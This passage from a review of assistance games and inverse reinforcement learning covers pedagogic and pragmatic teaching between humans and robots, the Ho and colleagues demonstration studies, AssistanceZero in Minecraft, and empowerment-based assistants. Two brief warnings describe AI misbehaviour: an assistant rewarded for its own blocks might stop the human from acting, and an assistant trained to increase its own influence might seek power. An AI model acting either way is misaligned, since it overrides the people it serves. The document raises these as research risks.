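- the distance between the inferred and the true rewards

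The instructive human did better on all three measures, with F statistics above 962 and p < 0.0001. These statistics show that the advantage is consistent, but not how much reward it is worth. On the second and third measures, the advantage was larger with 3 landmarks than with 10, which the researchers take as a sign that fewer weights are easier to teach. The three measures were only loosely related (Cronbach's α, a measure of agreement, was 0.47), so a robot with a more accurate map did not always choose better paths.

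None of the measures includes the reward the human gives up while demonstrating, so the experiment shows that the robot does better after an instructive demonstration, but not that the two players earn more in total.

### How rational the robot should expect her to be

Maximum-entropy IRL has a parameter, which plays the role of β, for how close to optimal the robot expects the human to be. In a follow-up experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied this parameter and found that regret was lowest at intermediate values for the robot that learned from the instructive human.

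A smaller example shows why. Suppose the human divides ten steps between a window and a fireplace, choosing afresh at each step, and a step at the window is worth g more. The robot expects her to spend a fraction 1/(1 + exp(−βg)) of her steps at the window:

| Robot's β | Expected share if g = 0.2 | Expected share if g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 83% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

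In the first row, the robot expects the same behaviour whatever she prefers, so it learns nothing from her. In the last row, it expects a human with even a slight preference to stay at the window, so she cannot show how strong her preference is. With β = 2, she can show a slight preference by spending six steps at the window and a strong one by spending eight.

The simulated human can do this only because she knows which β the robot uses, so the experiment doesn't show which β would work best with a person who doesn't know it.

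### A human who teaches and a robot that expects it

The robot on the grid still assumed that the human was a noisy expert, even when she was teaching. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* lets both players take the teaching into account. This could lead to an endless regress, because her best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, which depends on why the robot thinks she chose it. The paper avoids the regress by adapting a 2014 model of human teaching by Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths to look for a policy for the human and an interpretation for the robot that are consistent with each other.

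In each round the human sees the robot's action a_A before she chooses her own. Four equations define the solution:

π_H(a_H | s, b, a_A; θ) ∝ exp[β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_A; θ)]

b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, b, a_A; θ) · b(θ)

π_A(s, b) = the a_A that maximizes Σ_θ Σ_{a_H} b(θ) · π_H(a_H | s, b, a_A; θ) · Q(s, b, a_H, a_A; θ)

Q(s, b, a_H, a_A; θ) = r(s, a_H, a_A; θ) + γ · E[Q(s′, b′, a_H′, π_A(s′, b′); θ)]

In the first equation, the human is Boltzmann-rational, but her values Q now include the effect of her action on the robot's belief. The second is Bayes' rule with her policy as the likelihood. In the third, the robot chooses the action that is best on average, and the fourth adds the value of later rounds to the reward of this one. The equations are circular because Q depends on the new belief b′, which depends on Q through her policy.

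We can solve them for the block-building game. Goal A needs two more blocks at the side, and goal B needs one at the side and one on top. The human places a block, then the robot places one, and the right shape is worth 1 point. We set β = 5 and the robot's initial probability for A to 1/4.

Suppose the robot will respond to a block at the side with another at the side. For a human who wants A, starting at the side is then worth 1 and starting on top 0. For one who wants B, the values are reversed. The first human therefore starts at the side with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + 1), or 99.3%, and the second with probability 0.7%. When the robot sees a block at the side, its belief in A becomes

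(1/4 · 0.993) / (1/4 · 0.993 + 3/4 · 0.007) ≈ 0.98.

The robot's best response is then to put its own block at the side, as we supposed, so the solution is consistent.

But there is a second consistent solution. Suppose the robot will respond to a block at the side with one on top. Whatever the human does, she then fails if she wants A and succeeds if she wants B. She therefore chooses at random, so the robot's belief that she wants A stays at 1/4, and a block on top is its best response. The players build the right shape 75% of the time in this solution and 99.3% in the first. The paper leaves the choice between such solutions to future work.

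Its own test is a cooking game with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Both players can chop or slice, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. In one example, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. In the second turn, she waits instead of adding spinach. A pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup, because she would have added spinach if she wanted salad. A robot running standard IRL fails to infer soup from the same actions.

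With four equally likely recipes, the probabilities of cooking the right one are:

| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Human never errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert human, IRL robot | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

A pedagogic human who errs fairly often (β = 2.5) does about as well as an expert who never errs. When the human errs very often, teaching hardly helps. These figures compare two matched pairs of players, so they don't show whether the gain comes from the human's teaching or the robot's interpretation. The game is also tiny, although a faster planning method from Malik and colleagues later made somewhat larger cooking games solvable.

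### One round of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid the bad solution in the block-building game by reasoning upwards from a human who ignores the robot. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute what a human would do if she acted as if she were alone.
2. Compute how a robot that expects such a human would respond to each action, assuming that it sometimes errs.
3. Compute the best action for a human who expects that robot.
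4. Have the real robot interpret what it sees as the action of the human in step 3.

The errors in step 2 are essential. Suppose each correctly placed block earns 1 point and each misplaced one loses 1, and the robot's belief in A again starts at 1/4. After a block at the side, the imagined robot believes in A with probability 0.4 and so leans towards placing its block on top. If it chooses with Boltzmann probabilities and its own β is 1, it nevertheless places its block at the side 40% of the time. The human in step 3 then faces these expected scores:

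| | Starts at the side | Starts on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wants A | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Wants B | 1.20 | 1.76 |

The human should start at the side if she wants A and on top if she wants B, so the position of her first block reveals her goal. If the imagined robot never made mistakes, both scores in the first row would be 0 and both in the second would be 2, so she would have no reason to prefer either move, as in the bad solution.

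Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies for the whole game under two conditions. Each goal must have best first moves that are not best for any other goal, and after any of these signalling moves the players must still be able to earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Checking the conditions takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. Both conditions are restrictive, since the first can't hold if there are more goals than human actions, and the second fails when a woman has to use the wrong appliance to signal that she wants lemon.

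The guarantee also assumes a human who never errs. With a less reliable human, the result depends on how much noise the designer gives the imagined robot. If the human's β is 5 and the imagined robot's is 1, a block at the side raises the real robot's belief in A from 25% to 86%. The belief reaches only 40% if the imagined robot's β is 0.01, and 29% if it is 10. At 0.01, the imagined robot acts almost at random, so a human who wants B gains little from starting on top. At 10, it errs so rarely that the first move makes little difference, whether the human wants A or B.

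Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method only on this two-goal game. They report the robot's beliefs for many settings but not how often a team would succeed over a range of tasks.

### When the robot expects the wrong human

In these simulations, the pragmatic robot always has a partner who behaves as it expects. In the block-building game, we can work out what happens when she doesn't. If nobody errs and A is the goal a quarter of the time, the players build the right shape this often:

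| | Human ignores the robot | Human teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects a human who ignores it | 75% | 75% |
| Robot expects a teacher | 62.5% | 100% |

When she wants B, the human who ignores the robot starts at the side half the time. A robot that expects a teacher then infers that she wants A and completes the wrong shape. Expecting a teacher is therefore better in this task only if more than a third of users teach.

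Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond to this kind of worry by pointing out that a pragmatic robot gives the human more control. Once she knows how it responds, she can always get the shape she wants, whereas she can't get shape A with the other robot.

Simulations like these can show that informative behaviour helps when each player has the right model of the other. But the programmer decides how the simulated human behaves, so we need recordings of real people to tell which column of the table they belong in. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) collected such recordings for *Showing versus Doing* and found that even standard IRL algorithms learned more from people who were teaching a task than from people who were just doing it.

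### Changing the teacher or the learner

Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, varied the teacher and the learner separately. Both were simulated robot arms, and the goals were 35 possible arrangements of three blocks. The teacher demonstrated a goal, the learner guessed which one it was, and the teacher said whether the guess was right. The learner also practised reaching the goals.

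A pedagogic teacher earned extra reward in training when it could identify its own goal from its movements. When the red and green blocks started close together and the blue one was further away, an ordinary teacher showed "blue next to red" by moving the blue block, which looked the same as its demonstration of "all three together." The pedagogic teacher moved the red block to the blue one, away from the green. In 500 situations that allowed such confusion, the ordinary teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous 64% of the time and the pedagogic teacher's 9%.

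A pragmatic learner received the same kind of extra reward for recognizing its own goals. The first three columns of results are for 100 demonstrations per goal. The combined score is the product of the two success rates, and the last column gives it for 1,000 demonstrations per goal:

| Teacher | Learner | Goals recognized | Goals reached | Combined score | Combined score, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
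| Ordinary | Ordinary | 31% | 50% | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Pedagogic | Ordinary | 50% | 63% | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary | Pragmatic | 61% | 85% | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 69% | 89% | 0.62 | 0.82 |

With few demonstrations, changing the learner helped more than changing the teacher, and changing both helped most. With ten times as many demonstrations, the differences were much smaller.

In Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' simulations, a pragmatic learner did better than an ordinary one even when the teacher wasn't pedagogic. The pragmatic robot in the block-building game went wrong with such a partner because it assumed that the partner was teaching. This learner assumes nothing about the teacher's intentions and has only practised making its own goals recognizable. However, the results are averages over only five training runs, and the learner also receives the teacher's verdict on each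 guess, which gives it information that actions alone would not.

### Keeping track of what the learner knows

Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, simulated a teacher who tailors each lesson to what the learner already believes. The reward is a weighted sum of features. In each lesson, the teacher shows two trajectories and indicates which is better. This rules out all weights that would rank them the other way round.

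A learner that picks the pair does so without knowing the answer, so it gains at most one bit on average. A teacher who knows the answer can pick a pair that rules out three quarters of the remaining candidates, which gives the learner two bits. In the simulations, a teacher who knew the learner's beliefs perfectly needed about half as many rounds as a learner that picked its own pairs.

This advantage shrank when four teachers took turns and none of them saw the others' lessons. For example, one person in a household might teach a robot where the cutlery goes, and another might later teach it where the mug goes. If the first person then also teaches it where the mug goes, the robot learns nothing from that lesson.

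Mirenzi and Admoni let the learner correct its teacher's picture of what it believes by presenting a pair of trajectories that the learner can already rank. The learner can choose a pair that summarizes its average belief, or make a targeted correction with a pair that rules out as much as possible of what the teacher wrongly thinks the learner still considers possible. In a two-dimensional example, the teacher's picture was two bits out of date. The summary corrected 0.68 bits of this, and the targeted correction fixed all of it. Targeted corrections also recovered more of the lost advantage than summaries did in simulations with 10 to 30 features.

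Unlike the human in a CIRL game, someone who shares a robot with her family has not seen everything it has seen, so she can't always work out what it believes. A signalling code between a human and an assistant therefore has to be maintained if other people also use the assistant.

### Learning first or helping at once

The robot learned before acting on the navigation grid, but did both at once in the cooking game. According to *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), one reason to combine learning and acting is that an assistant that learns while it helps can reduce the uncertainty that matters for its next decisions.

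In the kitchen with eight equally likely wishes, a robot that first learns the exact wish needs three yes-or-no answers. A robot that only has to fetch the right vessel can ask whether the woman needs a mug, which she does for four of the wishes, and if not, whether she needs a bowl. It needs 1.5 answers on average. If it later has to know the exact wish, it needs another 1.625 on average, for a total of 3.125. Postponing these extra questions therefore means fewer questions on average unless the robot is more than about 92% likely to need the answers.

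An assistant that helps immediately may also act on a wrong guess. *MindZero* (2026) includes a simulated task in which a human wants to bring together two blocks of particular colours, and a helper must infer which ones at every step while helping. The score is how much faster the human finishes with the helper than without it. The helper can contribute little if it infers the goal late, but it can lose a lot of time on the wrong blocks if it commits too early. If correct help saved four moves and wrong help wasted six, for example, the helper should act on a guess only if it was more than 60% sure.

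Laidlaw and colleagues add that an assistance game gives the assistant a reason to resolve its uncertainty by interacting with the user. They tested their Minecraft assistant in simulation and with people, and the next section covers the tests with people.

An assistant can also help without learning a reward. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase the influence of the human's actions on what happens next, so that she can reach a wide range of outcomes. This assistant can't pursue a wrongly inferred goal, because it doesn't infer one. But a person doesn't always need a wide range of outcomes. If she has already decided to have tea, for example, she gains nothing from a robot that keeps the stove free for soup.

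## What studies with people show

### Showing and doing

Real people have to think of teaching on their own, whereas simulated humans can be programmed to do it. To test whether people do, Ho and colleagues recruited workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. They asked some workers only to do a task and others to show it to somebody else.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved across a grid to one of three marked squares. The "do" group earned a bonus for reaching the right square. The "show" group's bonus depended on the performance of a partner who saw their path but didn't know the target. Participants could reach two of the targets either by a path that pointed clearly at the target or by one that also suggested a different target for part of the way. Out of three trials per target, the show group took the clearer path 1.82 times on average and the do group 1.05 times. The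 instructions account for about 22% of the variation between participants.

The second experiment had 58 participants and more information to teach. Orange, purple and blue tiles could each be safe or make participants lose 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. All participants knew which colours were safe. Those in the show group also knew that someone else would watch their path, apply the lesson on another grid and add to their bonus. They wandered over several safe colours and revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the do group. After they reached their first coloured tile, 87% of their visits were to coloured tiles, compared with 82% in the do group.

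Extra steps and safe tiles carried no penalty, so people could wander without losing reward, and the two groups earned about the same on the grid. The experiment therefore shows that people choose the more informative of several equally good actions, but not that they will give up reward to inform someone.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, had people play a game in which informative moves could lose them points. Players lost 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile they landed on. Green tiles could throw a player two squares forward instead of one, with probability 3/4 if they were "strong" and 1/4 if they were "weak." Players in the show group won 50 points if a partner could tell which kind of green tile they had, and lost 50 if not. A player who tries to jump over a red tile from a strong green one lands on the red tile a quarter of the time, losing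 2.5 points on average. Since a right answer from the partner is worth 100 points more than a wrong one, the jump is worth making if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 2.5 percentage points.

Eighty new participants played this game. The show group made 0.71 more jumps per round than the do group, and the odds that a jump risked landing on red were about 2.7 times as high. A risky jump is especially informative to a partner who reasons about intentions, because normally only someone who expects the jump to work would try it.

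The 2020 paper also covers the coloured tiles, but apparently with the same 58 demonstrators as in 2016, so the replication is the study with green tiles. The paper adds observers, who watched the recorded paths and judged what the tiles did. Watching a demonstrator who was showing rather than just doing multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 1.5 for the coloured tiles and more than doubled them for the green ones. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate multiplied the odds by only 1.14 for the coloured tiles and made no detectable difference for the green ones, although that study had 320 observers. For an observer who would otherwise be right 75% of the time, a factor of 1.5 means 82% and 1.14 means 77%.

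Most of the benefit thus came from how the demonstrator acted, and little from telling the observer about it. Knowing that an action is a demonstration may matter more when the action would otherwise seem pointless. Ho and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Butler and Markman in which an adult placed a block on some paper clips, which stuck to it. Four-year-olds tried harder to pick up clips with a similar block if the adult had first told them to watch, but three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

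### When the assistant misjudges the human

An assistant that expects teaching may meet someone who isn't teaching, and the reverse can happen too. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared the two mistakes. They call a human *literal* if she ignores the observer, and an assistant literal if it assumes such a human. Write H₀ and R₀ for the literal human and assistant, H₁ for a human who teaches a literal assistant, and R₁ for the pragmatic assistant that expects H₁. If U is the shared payoff, then in any game

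U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁. The second holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with the literal assistant as a literal human would. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to H₀. A literal assistant with a teacher therefore never does worse than a pragmatic assistant with a literal human.

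The block-building game fits this ranking, but the ranking isn't enough to decide which assistant to build, because the pragmatic assistant does better in the game if more than a third of users teach. The theorem guarantees only that the literal assistant has the better worst case.

Milli and Dragan then gave both assistants the coloured-tile paths that Ho and colleagues had recorded in 2016 and had them pick the most likely of the eight reward functions. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic assistant did worse with the do group than the literal assistant did with the show group. More surprisingly, it did slightly but not significantly worse than the literal assistant even with the show group. It had done better with simulated teachers, so real people must teach differently from the model.

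One difference is that not everyone taught. The teaching model fitted better than the literal model for only 70% of the show group. When the researchers simulated a group in which 70% of people taught, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. The pragmatic assistant was still more accurate, so a mixture of teachers and non-teachers can't be the whole explanation.

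Giving the pragmatic assistant a model that predicted people's paths better didn't help either. Milli and Dragan prove that better prediction can even lead to worse inference. In a kitchen version of their example, three people want tea, and two of them go to the kettle while one opens a cupboard. Six want soup, and four of them take a saucepan while two open the cupboard. An accurate model predicts that each group opens the cupboard a third of the time. With this model, a robot that initially considers tea and soup equally likely learns nothing from seeing someone open the cupboard. With a worse model, in which people who want soup open the cupboard two thirds of the time, the robot assigns soup a probability of 2/3. This is correct, since two of the three people at the cupboard want soup.

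The accurate model does worse here only because the robot's prior is wrong and the other model's error happens to cancel that mistake. With the right prior, the accurate model would be better at both prediction and inference. But designers rarely know the right prior, so they still risk worse inference if they choose a model of people by how well it predicts actions.

### Building houses together

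These experiments involved at most eight possible reward functions, compared with more than 10^400 in the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues. The player builds a house in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which holds air or one of nine other block types. She can see a blueprint, but the assistant can't. Their shared score rises by one point for every action that brings the structure one step closer to the blueprint and falls by one point for every action that takes it one step further away.

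An assistant can't store a probability for each of 10^400 houses. The researchers' system, AssistanceZero, instead uses a neural network that estimates how likely each block type is at each position, which takes only 11,000 numbers. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know the reward and the next state, but both now depend on a goal the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore predicts them:

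1. The network reads the history of the game. It predicts the blueprint and the human's next action, suggests actions for the assistant and estimates the future reward.
2. The search tries a promising assistant action, draws a human action from the prediction and works out the resulting state.
3. It averages the reward over the predicted blueprints. An action that is right with probability p and otherwise wrong is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points.
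4. After many such trials, the assistant takes an action, favouring those the search tried most often.
5. During training, the network learns to match the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the human's real actions and the true blueprint.

The researchers compared this with PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns from rewards without planning ahead. Both assistants worked with a simulated human that imitated recorded players, on houses they had not seen in training:

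| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

"Building actions" are placing and breaking blocks. The researchers think PPO failed because most of its early blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best version got credit only for its own blocks. The researchers warn that giving credit this way could give an assistant a reason to stop the human from acting so it can do the work itself.

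AssistanceZero depends on its memory of the player. A version whose network had no memory of earlier steps contributed nothing. The search mattered during training, but the trained network did just as well without it.

The choice of simulated human mattered too. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight of them with recordings of five people. In this game, the two that simply maximized reward, one of them approximately Boltzmann-rational, predicted people's actions worst. They also finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25%. Assistants trained with these two did worst when paired with other simulated humans. The researchers chose a model that combines imitation with planning, which finished 26% of a house in the same time.

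With that simulated human, the researchers also tested two assistants trained the way companies train language-model assistants. One predicts the human's next action and takes it if confident, much as autocomplete does for programmers. The other starts from the same network and learns to imitate a human expert helping players. These assistants built 2.3% and 2.9% of the house, respectively, compared with 26.0% for AssistanceZero, which cut the human's building actions from 245 to 179. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual next stage in training a language model, because it is hard to apply to this game.

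Then 16 people tried the assistants. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. The researchers didn't tell participants anything about their partners. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave the imitating assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0, with 90% confidence intervals of 0.3 to 0.5 points either way. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test). They particularly liked how it responded to corrections. If it had placed several wrong blocks, they could break one or two and it would remove the others.

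Sixteen people are enough to detect a large difference between assistants, but too few to estimate how much each kind of player would benefit. The players also had a blueprint, so they knew exactly what they wanted. The study doesn't reveal whether they changed how they built in order to inform the assistant, as the show group did on the coloured tiles.

### How soon help can begin

We can use the counting bound to work out how many actions a player would need to name her house exactly. She can wait, move in six directions, break a block at any of 1,100 positions or place one of ten block types there, for a total of

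7 + 1,100 + 11,000 = 12,107 actions.

Distinguishing 10^400 houses therefore takes at least 98 actions (400 / log₁₀ 12,107 ≈ 97.96). (Laidlaw and colleagues count over 20,000 possible actions, which seems to include handing blocks to another player. This version of the game doesn't use those actions, but including them would lower the minimum to 92.) A player can reach only nearby blocks, so most of these actions are usually unavailable. With 100 available at a time, she would need at least 200 actions.

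For comparison, the simulated human working alone used 245 building actions to finish 90% of a house. If an assistant waited for an exact message, the human would have taken at least 98 actions before the assistant placed its first block, even with a perfect code, which no real player knows.

The assistant can start much earlier because it earns points for each block. An action that is either right or wrong has a positive expected reward when p is above 1/2, regardless of the rest of the house. The largest floor plan in the game is 9 by 8, with 30 squares around the edge and 42 inside. Once the player has dug enough of the edge to show its shape, the assistant can dig out the interior without knowing anything about the roof. Real houses are also regular, with straight walls and level tops. If the assistant has built the walls too high, the player can break a single block to show the right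 height for all of them.

Exact identification is also a strict standard for judging an assistant. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tests whether language models can infer the hidden parts of a person's goal from her plan. An answer counts as correct only if it contains every hidden part and nothing else, so a model can find most of the goal and still fail. An assistant could still be useful by acting on the parts it found, provided it added no wrong ones.

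### When the human can type

If the Minecraft player could type, she could send far more distinct signals. If each word she wrote were one of 100 sensible continuations, 200 words could distinguish 10^400 messages, so the number of available actions would no longer be the main limit. The players also wouldn't have to invent a code, because they already share a language.

Spoken instructions depend on the teacher and learner giving the words the same meaning. *Show or Tell?* describes a teaching game in which the two sometimes perceived their surroundings differently, which affected teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration. For example, a robot that can't distinguish two mugs by colour can't identify "the blue one," but it can still detect which mug a person picks up. In the game, however, demonstrations were less likely than language to convey nuances.

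Finding out what someone wants can be hard even when both parties share a language. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), 50 people each questioned a language model that played a shopper with a specific wish. After up to 15 turns, they ranked 15 products. Their first choice was right 48% of the time (standard error 7 percentage points), compared with 7% for a random guess. Someone who had the list and knew what to ask could identify the right product from four reliable yes-or-no answers. Accuracy ranged from 18% for travel mugs to 67% for antacids and dog treats, but these figures are rough because each product had only about ten sessions.

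Questions also take effort to answer, so an assistant should ask only when the answer is likely to improve its help enough to justify that effort. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) builds this decision into an assistance game in which θ is a description in ordinary language. The assistant plans with a model of the user that deliberately differs from the simulated user in the test. This makes the test fairer than most of the earlier simulations, where the robot knew exactly how its partner chose.

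A good question can have another drawback that such a calculation may miss. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions with a language-model assistant that either did or didn't ask clarifying questions. Some of its answers violated a constraint the person had stated. Participants who had been asked questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept an error if it concerned something the assistant had asked about.

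In an assistance game, corrections are also evidence of what a person wants, and the Minecraft players relied on them. If a question leads a person to stop checking the assistant's work, the assistant gets her answer but may lose the correction that would have shown it had misused that answer. Satisfaction ratings would not reveal this problem, since Zheng and colleagues found that ratings rose while people overlooked more errors.

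People can also report only the preferences they know they have. Someone buying her first travel mug may not learn that she cares about its weight until she has carried it around for a week. Simulated users don't have this difficulty if a programmer writes their preferences into their instructions, and they may differ from people in other ways. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) reports how one assistant scored on a programming task with five different language models playing the user. Its score for respecting the user's preferences ranged from 83 to 96, and its score for asking well ranged from 75 to 89. With scores varying this much, a ranking of assistants based on one simulated user may not hold for another, let alone for people.

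### Helping without inferring a reward

An assistant might avoid some of these problems by increasing the person's influence instead of inferring her goal. Myers and colleagues proposed this approach, called *empowerment*, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*.

Suppose a programmer has time for five more steps. The first three are routine whatever she is writing, and each later step is a choice among four options. Working alone, she can reach 4² = 16 different programs. If the assistant does the routine steps, she can use all five of her steps for choices and reach 4⁵ = 1,024 programs. Her influence rises from 4 bits to 10 without the assistant having to learn which program she wants.

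The assistant still needs a model of her behaviour to predict which steps are routine, though this may be easier to get right than a model of her preferences. If it treats a real choice as routine, it makes the decision for her, and she has to notice and undo it.

Giving her more options can even harm her. The 1,024 programs might all be worthless to her, while the one she needs is among 16 that the assistant has made harder to reach. Having to make more choices also gives her more chances to make a mistake. If she gets 10% of them wrong, she makes at least one mistake 19% of the time with two choices and 41% of the time with five.

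Ellis and colleagues tested their assistant with people on two problems, too few to show how often the widest choice is also the most helpful. They also warn that someone could train an assistant to increase its own influence, which would make it seek power regardless of the task. They argue that their method doesn't carry this risk because it is designed for collaborating with a human. That answer works for a single user, but when several people share an assistant, giving one of them more influence may leave the others with less.
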